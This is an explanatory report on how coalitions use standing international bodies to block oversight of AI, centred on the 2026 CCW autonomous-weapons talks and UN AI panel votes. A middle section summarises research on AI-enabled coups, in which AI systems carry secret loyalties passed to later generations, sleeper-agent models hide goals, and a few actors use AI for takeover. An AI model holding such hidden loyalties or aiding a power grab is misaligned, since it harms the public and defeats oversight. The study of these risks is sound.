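# How coalitions use standing multilateral bodies to entrench power or block oversight of AI

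## How a standing international body can entrench power or block oversight

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 21 November 2026, its parties agreed at a conference in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision. They did not authorize negotiations on a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

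The regular meetings of the convention's parties form a standing body, an international institution that, unlike a one-off summit, has continuing membership, rules of procedure and usually a secretariat. States create such bodies so that they don't have to decide at every meeting who may speak, who may vote and who pays. This permanence is useful to all of them, but a coalition can exploit it. A coalition here is a minority of members, or a group of companies, that coordinates inside or around the body. It may seek to entrench power, which means making a distribution of power hard to reverse even after the conditions that produced it have changed. It may also want to escape oversight, which is the power of someone other than an AI system's developer or user to inspect the system, set limits on it or penalize its misuse. Both aims matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose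 systems at a given time, because few states and companies can build them.

How far a coalition gets depends on the body's rules and procedures, starting with membership, since existing members usually control who else may join. The agenda determines which proposals reach a decision and in what form, and the chair of a meeting has considerable power over it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how, early in 2026, the chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons planned to skip general debate, take delegations through his draft box by box and discourage new ideas. He had ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of time, but a chair with a stake in the text could use the same technique.

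The voting rule determines how many members it takes to pass a decision, and so how few can block one. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member formally objects. A qualified majority rule requires a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. Weighted voting gives some members more voting power than others, for example based on how much money they have invested. A veto lets a named member block a decision alone.

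The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, drafts documents and keeps records. In a monitoring body, it may also hold the only inspection data that all members accept. Members fund its budget, so a large contributor has influence beyond its formal voting power.

A mandate is the written task that members give to a committee or group, often with an end date. The autonomous weapons group had instructions to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and its mandate ran only to 2026. When a mandate has an end date, it matters what happens if members reach no decision. If the mandate lapses unless members renew it by consensus, a state that wants inspections to stop can end them alone by refusing renewal. If the mandate continues by default, that state must persuade enough other members to close it.

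### Routes to entrenchment and to blocked oversight

A coalition can entrench itself by writing lasting privileges into a body's founding document. The standard example is the UN Charter of 1945, which gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its substantive decisions. Amendments to the Charter take effect only if all five ratify them, so any one of the five can block a proposal to abolish the veto. The list of permanent seats has not changed since 1945, although economic and military power has shifted considerably. Less conspicuous privileges can work in the same way, such as a reserved place on a governing board, votes in proportion to the first round of investment, or a right to nominate the director. Any such privilege is lasting only if the amendment rule prevents outsiders from voting it away.

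Members can also entrench a lead by controlling a scarce input and denying it to outsiders. For AI, the obvious such input is computing hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of global AI computing capacity. As in a cartel, each supplier gains by selling to customers the others refuse. A standing body makes it harder to do this unnoticed, because its members meet regularly, share lists of forbidden buyers and exchange information.

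These figures show that supply is narrow, but not that any coalition has used an international body to exploit that. Denying supply also gives the excluded states a strong reason to build a substitute, and any power a coalition entrenches this way lasts only while supply remains scarce.

Blocking oversight is generally easier than entrenching power, because blockers can stop a decision without agreeing on an alternative. Any one of the 128 countries that have ratified the weapons convention can do this, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of 128 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass only about 28% of the time. This is not a forecast, since states do not decide independently and a lone objector suffers diplomatically.

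A coalition can avoid the embarrassment of an open refusal by letting a decision pass but narrowing its scope. It may exempt a class of users, turn a requirement into a recommendation, or limit inspectors to information that governments volunteer. The body then formally has an oversight instrument, but one that does not cover the systems that worried people most. These cases are harder to judge than outright refusals because a narrow treaty may have been the most anyone could get.

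A coalition can also end existing oversight by letting a monitoring mandate lapse without renewal. The loss is more concrete than in a failed negotiation, because an inspection body that already has staff and methods stops reporting on a date everyone knew in advance.

These moves let a minority prevail, but none is an abuse in itself. A small state can use the consensus rule to keep large states from imposing obligations it never accepted, and a government may honestly think that a proposed inspector is partisan or a proposed rule is premature. Whether the minority should have prevailed depends on its reasons.

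### Why institutions outlast the conditions that produced them

When an international body serves a few members so well, the others often stay and keep its rules even once they could leave or rewrite them. The political scientist Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, looks for the reason in the settlements that followed major wars, above all those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that wins such a war gains a windfall of power. It can dominate other states, go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that others accept. Ikenberry argues that leading states increasingly chose the third option and used institutions to "lock in" a favourable order.

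In this bargain, the leader gives up some short-term gains and accepts some limits on its conduct. Weaker states accept rules that favour the leader in return for a lower risk that it will dominate or abandon them. The leader benefits later, when its relative power has declined but the rules remain. Ikenberry acknowledges that weaker states that expect this decline might do better to wait and bargain then. He answers partly that extreme disparities in power make waiting dangerous, which increases both the leader's capacity to offer such a bargain and the others' incentive to accept it. Once the institutions exist, they are "sticky" because states adapt their routines to them, further agreements form around them, and alternatives become harder to organise. NATO, the Western military alliance, survived the end of the Cold War even though it had no obvious function for a time.

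In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2009) argues that some participants in institution-building have much more influence than others, especially those who can remove the status quo as an option. He calls this capacity "go-it-alone power", and his main example in that chapter is the European monetary regime. His account of why outsiders join is less benign than that of many theories, which treat institution-building as a joint enterprise that benefits every member, since any that did not gain would have stayed out.

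Suppose, for example, that a state values a world without the institution at 5, membership at 3, and exclusion from an institution that others have formed at 1. If the founders need its consent, it refuses and keeps 5. If they can profitably proceed without it, 5 is no longer available, and the state chooses 3 over 1. It joins freely and signs the same document as everyone else, but it is worse off than before the founders began. The founders' threat to proceed without the state is credible only if they would gain by doing so. Otherwise they are bluffing, and the state can wait.

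The political scientist Terry Moe more bluntly compares the same structure to a robber who offers "your money or your life". According to reading notes on Moe's *Power and political institutions*, he concedes that handing over the money is still a voluntary choice, which ordinary rational choice models can represent. That seems right, but a long list of signatories is then evidence that members preferred joining to staying out, and little evidence that they wanted the body to exist.

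Ikenberry also makes a serious case that the institutions that lock in a favourable order restrain the state that built them. Otherwise, weaker states would have had no reason to trust that state. He compares the result to a domestic constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do, so losers accept defeat because their losses are limited and temporary. After 1945 the United States tried to bind others while leaving itself as free as possible, but on his account it still ended up with some limits on how it could use its power. On this view, a standing body with a dominant member may be the best protection the other states can get, because without one they would face the same power with no rules.

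Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central idea, that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really bind states. Later events gave the doubt some force, and Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, revisited the argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, finds that rivalry and defection among major powers have increased uncertainty, but also finds "persistent resilience". Both sides of the debate predicted that the institutions would persist, but whether they restrain powerful states has to be judged separately for each body. Ikenberry argues that institutions bind best among democracies, so any AI body that includes both the United States and China falls outside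 the conditions in which he expects restraint to work well.

### Why AI might raise the stakes

These accounts all assume that the strong need something from the weak. Ikenberry's leading state wants the allegiance of others, and even Gruber's founders usually gain when outsiders join. Advanced AI might weaken that assumption. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the best-developed version of this argument, but for politics within a single country.

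Their starting point is that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers must obey, officials must administer and workers must produce, and each group can refuse. AI systems that replaced these people would remove the chance of refusal. The authors have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. This is a different threshold from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. They name three risk factors:

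- Leaders could make an AI workforce singularly loyal to themselves. A head of state might insist, for example, that military robots obey his orders, with no clear instruction on what they should do when an order is illegal.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive could direct loyal AI systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on until some descendant of those systems was running military equipment. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
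- A few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, and use them to design weapons, hack into forces that others command or plan a takeover. They might not need to control much, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

The paper is about coups, and its central argument does not involve international bodies, so applying it to them is an analogy. The analogy depends on a member that has both the motive and the means to stop the rest of a coalition from abusing the body. Its means are usually things the others want from it, such as markets, troops, skilled people or a signature that lends legitimacy. If AI supplied most of these to whoever controlled the best systems, that member would still want to prevent abuse but would lose much of its leverage. Forethought also advises governments to avoid centralising AI development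 in one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, and that advice applies equally to a project that several governments own together.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, which gives some idea of how many people who could have refused to take part a large project once needed. The profile also lists developments that would keep power spread out: the number of frontier companies might grow, laggards might catch up quickly, and AI might make it easier for citizens to monitor governments.

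The worst outcome in this literature is extreme power concentration, a term that needs a strict definition because a loose one could cover any committee dominated by one side. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over resistance. Their definition of extreme AI-driven concentration requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that the group use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They list companies capturing governance bodies as one way the disempowerment could happen, but a captured body would meet at most part of the definition. As 80,000 Hours observes, no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a group that seized one would still be far from extreme power concentration.

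### The test for each case

Readers can ask four questions to check a claim that a coalition used a standing body to entrench itself or block oversight: who coordinated, which rule they used, what changed, and whether anyone could reverse the change.

Showing that states coordinated requires evidence beyond similar votes, because states with similar interests will vote alike without ever speaking to each other. Naming the rule the coalition used helps avoid crediting the institution with something a powerful state would have obtained without it. Any change also has to be measured against what was already in place, since blocking a new treaty leaves oversight as it was, while ending an inspection regime reduces it.

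How hard an outcome is to reverse depends on who must agree to reverse it. Members can reintroduce a defeated resolution the next year, but a charter clause that only its beneficiaries can repeal may outlast its drafters. Members who cannot win inside a body may also try forum shifting, moving the issue to another body or to a new one. They can get a decision that way, but it may not cover the states whose conduct they wanted to oversee, since those states can decline to take part.

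## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva: one state can stop a treaty

States concluded the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980. Most of its weapons rules are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or problem, such as mines and booby traps. The obvious way to regulate autonomous weapons under the CCW would be to add a sixth protocol, which would require consensus among the 128 parties.

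CCW parties also need consensus on procedure. Members of many international bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but CCW parties cannot, as Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. A state that dislikes a proposed treaty can therefore object to the agenda or the list of speakers without ever arguing against the treaty itself. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his sympathies show, but his reports give the fullest account of the drafting.

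The parties to this forum have not restricted a new category of weapon since 1995, when they banned blinding lasers. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the Guardian's reporting, says they have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, but this omits a protocol they adopted in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Twelve years of talks

Discussions on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Two years later the Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting that the parties hold about every five years, created an expert group open to all of them. The group's 2021 session ended without an agreed report, so its Belgian chair issued the draft as a summary under his own responsibility. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, names India and Cuba in particular among the objectors. Cuba later co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*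 (2025), a draft resolution supporting the talks, so an objection in the expert group does not by itself show that a state opposes regulation. The Sixth Review Conference, at the end of 2021, also failed to agree on rules, after opposition from Russia and the US in particular, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this wording a carefully crafted formula. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not could both accept it. Even so, the meeting lost more than a day to Russian procedural objections, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition for a ban.

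The annual meetings then shrank. In 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so delegates met informally for three days (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2025 they agreed beforehand on a shortened format and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

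The expert group did better, and support grew for negotiating on the basis of its "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of comments. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states in favour at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 at the end. The draft's central requirement was "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Britain, Germany, Australia and Brazil supported this phrase in 2025, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

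At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the opponents changed the text. US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on edits and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists further cuts that Russia, the United States and others insisted on:

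- References to the design and development of weapons disappeared, which points towards rules on use alone and leaves manufacturers largely untouched.
- The scope shrank from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That leaves out human rights law, which also governs police forces.
- The words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability went. Without a traceability rule, an investigator may have no record from which to reconstruct why a machine fired.

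The group adopted the report by consensus, which Turkey joined only after putting its own understanding of the text on record. Despite its complaints, Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiations. The majority kept a draft, but the minority narrowed it by removing much of what would have made oversight possible.

### The review conference of November 2026

A few days earlier, on 12 and 13 November, the annual meetings on two existing protocols ended without adopting an agenda. Russia wanted observers to speak only in one segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and it wanted the whole segment to stop if any party complained of a breach. Løvold reports that the target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective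 veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected.

Russia raised the same demand when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November. The session stopped before noon without an agenda, and six hours later the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was still looking for a way to end the impasse, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The president cancelled several formal meetings, and delegates talked in private for much of the week, so the public record of the decisive hours is poor.

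Delegates had several plans before them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and reports based on the Guardian's coverage say these seven wanted a treaty within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority backed early in the week, and a one-year version with about a dozen supporters. The United States offered a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. France sought a compromise that mixed binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

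By Thursday evening the working parts of the 2028 proposal were all in square brackets, the sign for text that someone disputes. Løvold gives the stages by which the mandate then weakened:

1. On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a draft for a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what such a thing was, since the CCW is already a framework.
2. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
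3. At around 2:00 on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would bind anyone. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The parties adopted the result after 4:00. It gives them two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, and Thöni said afterwards that the parties will decide at the end whether it is binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

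The new mandate is for an instrument, while the old one covered only elements of one. Its verb, "elaborate", does not by itself rule out a treaty, since the General Assembly used the same word when it started work on the UN cybercrime convention. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas this one leaves the type of instrument open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the work would require intense negotiations in practice even though the mandate does not use that word. If so, Russia gained less from the wording than it appeared to. It can still block a binding instrument in 2028, however, because making the instrument binding will again require consensus.

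The procedural fight also kept the review conference from reviewing how states apply the existing protocols, as it is supposed to do, in a year of several wars. Nakamitsu regretted this as well.

### Who blocked the mandate

No account disputes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", but reports differ on whether it stood alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia. An unnamed diplomat told the news agency AFP on the last night that "only one delegation" was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Mother Jones and Khaama Press, which relays Reuters, name the United States and Israel as opponents alongside Russia. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries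 were behind Russia.

These reports partly describe different things. The United States and Israel clearly opposed an early binding treaty. Both voted against the General Assembly's call for negotiations in October, and Washington's own plan was non-binding. On the final text, the evidence points to Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Even Løvold, who blames both countries in the headline, attributes the last objections to Russia.

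The United States never had to block a binding mandate on its own, so this evidence doesn't show whether it would have. Under a consensus rule, one open objection is enough to block a proposal and spares other opponents the embarrassment of objecting, so counting objectors will tend to understate the opposition. There is also no good evidence that the United States and Russia coordinated. Their delegates weakened the same text in September, but a shared interest would explain that equally well, and in November the Americans criticised Russia's conditions on observers.

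The positions of Britain, France and Germany are less clear. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3, both drawing on the Guardian, listed all three with Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the powers that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. But the same articles also reported that European and NATO states expressed support or readiness for a new protocol. France and Germany are among the 44 names on a working paper that the United Nations (2025) published for the previous year's meeting, which declared the signatories ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Britain is not on the list, although it supported the wording on human control. A state can be ready to negotiate and still want part of the result to be voluntary, as France did in its compromise proposal. France and Germany were therefore open to new rules, but they may well have been reluctant to make all of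 them binding.

China's position is unclear. It abstained in the General Assembly in 2025 and 2026, yet reports based on the Guardian's coverage list it among the states that were open to a protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Russia's objection allowed China to maintain it without having to show what it would accept.

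### The objectors' reasons and the replies

The main legal argument against a rule on human control is that existing humanitarian law is enough. An army must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon it uses. On this view, the new rule would only add confusion. In the 2025 session, Russia called the phrase "human control" subjective and open to different interpretations, and the United States said it was new and not a requirement of humanitarian law.

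The second half of that is fair, but it is a weak objection to a treaty, because states negotiate treaties to create requirements that do not yet exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) answers the first half in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It argues that a person who launches an autonomous weapon will often not know who or what it will strike, or when and where, and so can hardly judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Its case is strongest for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, and weaker for a drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres towards a target a person has picked. According to Mother Jones, many drones in Ukraine are of the second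 kind, and armies value them because they can still reach the target when the enemy jams the pilot's link. Some of the resistance to a treaty would be justified if it treated the two kinds of weapon alike.

Another argument against a treaty without the leading military powers is that it would bind only the states with the least to give up. Thöni stressed that the CCW includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, and that is a real advantage over any rival forum. Supporters of such a treaty reply that having those members is worth little if they use their membership to prevent rules. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, rejected the US timetable of five years and said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

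Russia's stated objection on procedure was that the EU had abused its observer status to "politicise the discussion". That may not have been its only reason. Campaigners said Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine, and its head of delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that is true, no redrafting that night could have won Russia's agreement to negotiate, and the majority gained only a document that could be adopted by giving up its wording.

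### The same question under majority voting

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote, has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. A majority can pass its resolutions over any objection, but they do not bind states. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are from the full Assembly, and the 2026 vote took place in its disarmament committee.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
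|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Dawn reports 164 votes in favour for 2023, which is the committee's figure. The 2025 details come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2026 details come from The Straits Times.

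Support for the UN General Assembly's texts on autonomous weapons stayed at about the same level as their demands grew. The 2023 text called for states to address the problem urgently. The 2025 text called on CCW parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for the negotiations themselves. Over the same period, the United States moved from voting in favour to voting against. In 2026, 92% of the states that took a recorded position were in favour and five were against, but opposition from one of those five was enough to stop a treaty in Geneva.

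Not all of the 163 states that voted for the resolution want a binding treaty soon. Only about 100 countries asked for one at the review conference, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. Voting for a resolution commits a state to little. For example, France, Germany, Britain and Japan are not among the states that voted against or abstained in 2025, but where they stand is disputed. The Assembly can also do little on its own to supply the missing facts, because the UN's new scientific panel on AI excludes military uses.

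### Leaving the blocked forum

Supporters of a treaty have one unused option inside the CCW. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, or 65 of 128, can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and Stop Killer Robots says 66 have declared themselves ready to negotiate. But the objectors would also be invited, and under present practice they could stop that conference too.

States can also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, and they have done so twice after talks there fell short of what they wanted. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed on tighter restrictions on landmines but not on a ban. Canada then invited willing states to conclude a treaty banning them by the end of 1997. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the text. The United States took part, asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it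 did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

The landmine treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. They have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar path. In November 2006 CCW parties failed to agree on negotiations and settled for more expert talks. Norway announced its own process, which opened in February 2007 and produced a treaty in May 2008, after the 15 months Docherty mentions. More than 100 states have joined, and by the end of 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel again stayed out, as did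 Ukraine and Brazil. Brazil is now one of the seven states that lead the push on autonomous weapons.

States outside the treaties have kept using these weapons. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. The landmine treaty has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, and Al-Monitor (2026) links their withdrawals to threats from Russia. This is the most serious version of the objectors' argument about empty treaties, because members may come to regret joining if a dangerous neighbour stays out. But the treaty still led to the removal of tens of millions of mines, which no CCW protocol would have achieved, and in 2025 the General Assembly backed it by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Only Russia voted against, so most of the powers that refuse to join are evidently unwilling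 to oppose it in public.

Some of the states that now complain of obstruction, including Austria and Mexico, have used the consensus rule to block a proposal themselves. After the cluster munitions treaty was adopted, the United States, Russia, China and others supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many of the weapons the treaty bans. In 2011 about 50 states rejected the protocol because they feared it would give those weapons legal cover, and the proposal failed.

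A treaty made outside the Geneva talks would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them, but autonomy is largely software, which an army can add to an ordinary drone or remove from it. The states that stayed out would also include leading developers of the technology. The treaty could still bind the states that joined, including those whose companies make parts and software, and could make it harder for other states to present such weapons as normal.

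The 2026 outcome looks much like that of 2006, when the parties also refused to negotiate and voted themselves more time. Løvold had warned during the final night that the draft seemed designed to keep the subject inside the CCW for years. Governments that prefer to wait for the 2028 text now have a respectable reason to do so. A week before the result, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process.

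## The UN scientific panel on AI: outvoting a leading AI power

In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the members of a new scientific panel on AI by majority vote, over American objections. The United States had requested the vote and lost it 117 to 2.

This rule matters even when members seek consensus. The Assembly had planned to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Members voted on 12 October instead and adopted it by 153 to 3. The objection delayed the declaration by 17 days, whereas in the Geneva weapons talks it would have blocked the text.

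### What the Assembly created in 2025

The idea for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that UN members adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's website. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society.

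The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution requires them to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is for discussion and consensus-building. Neither body has the oversight powers to inspect a model, set binding limits or punish a developer. At most they can give governments a shared account of the facts, which any later oversight would need.

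Both bodies deal only with non-military uses, as TelecomLive's *UN Resolution on AI Governance* notes. That boundary is hard to apply to general-purpose systems, because a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an army.

The UN Secretary-General recommends the panel's members and the Assembly appoints them. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. The cap stops the United States or China from filling the panel with its own specialists, but it also leaves out some of the people who know frontier AI best. Members must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, which is a weaker protection because disclosure doesn't remove the conflict.

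States reached this design by compromise. A June 2025 draft gave fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", while the EU cared most about the panel's scientific independence. The Assembly then adopted the resolution by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could also have demanded a vote on the AI resolution but chose to let it pass.

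### The vote on the members

Six months later, the United States did ask for a vote, this time on the Secretary-General's list of 40 names. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative as calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, AP reported, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

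The complaint about selection deserves some attention because the Assembly received a single list to accept or reject, after three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General therefore had more control over who sat on the panel than the voting states did. The Group of 77 had also called for a transparent, merit-based process, according to its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), but it welcomed the list.

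The panel's membership gives less support to the warning about authoritarian influence. China has two of the 40 seats, the same number as the United States, and under the Assembly's rules no member can block a report. But much depends on rules the members had yet to write. Britain urged them to agree on and publish a procedure for using evidence and handling disagreements.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to one nominee, Russia's Andrei Neznamov, an expert in AI regulation. It said he had close links to Russian institutions, including the management of a large state-owned bank. Ukraine supported the panel itself and joined an EU statement welcoming it. But with all 40 names in a single vote, it could oppose Neznamov only by withholding support from the other 39.

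Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia was among the states that abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The 121 recorded positions leave out 72 UN members, so the result is better evidence of how isolated the opposition was than of how many governments wanted the panel.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

The majority was much smaller when Russia brought a resolution on AI governance to the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release. Russian media reported 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December.

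Russia sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Its title expresses support for the functioning of the panel and the Dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Its 13 points would affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and call for respect for human rights throughout the use of AI systems. The draft also opposes the monopolization of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. None of these provisions would give the panel new investigative powers.

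The EU nevertheless voted against a draft supporting two bodies it had welcomed. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had taken place there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes.

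The EU still supported the UN's involvement. Two months earlier, António Costa, the president of the European Council, had told the Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). He also said that a few large companies must not regulate the industry, a position close to Russia's on monopolies.

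More plausibly, the EU wanted to protect the 2025 compromise. If a bare majority can keep adding resolutions about the panel and the Dialogue, it can gradually shift priorities that all members had agreed on. Mexico shared some of this concern, voting for the draft but calling for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given both bodies. Russia's sponsorship of the draft probably mattered too, since Russia had spent the previous week in Geneva trying to limit when the EU could speak.

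Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. That was true but had no legal effect, because the Assembly's rules count only votes for and against. The 79 votes in favour were 58% of the votes counted, but came from 41% of UN members. Under a two-thirds rule, which the UN Charter reserves for budgets and other important questions, the draft would have needed 91 votes and failed. The February appointments would have passed easily under that rule.

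### Is the United States blocking oversight?

The United States has an interest in keeping others from supervising its companies. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposition to global rules would help some major powers preserve their superiority through monopoly.

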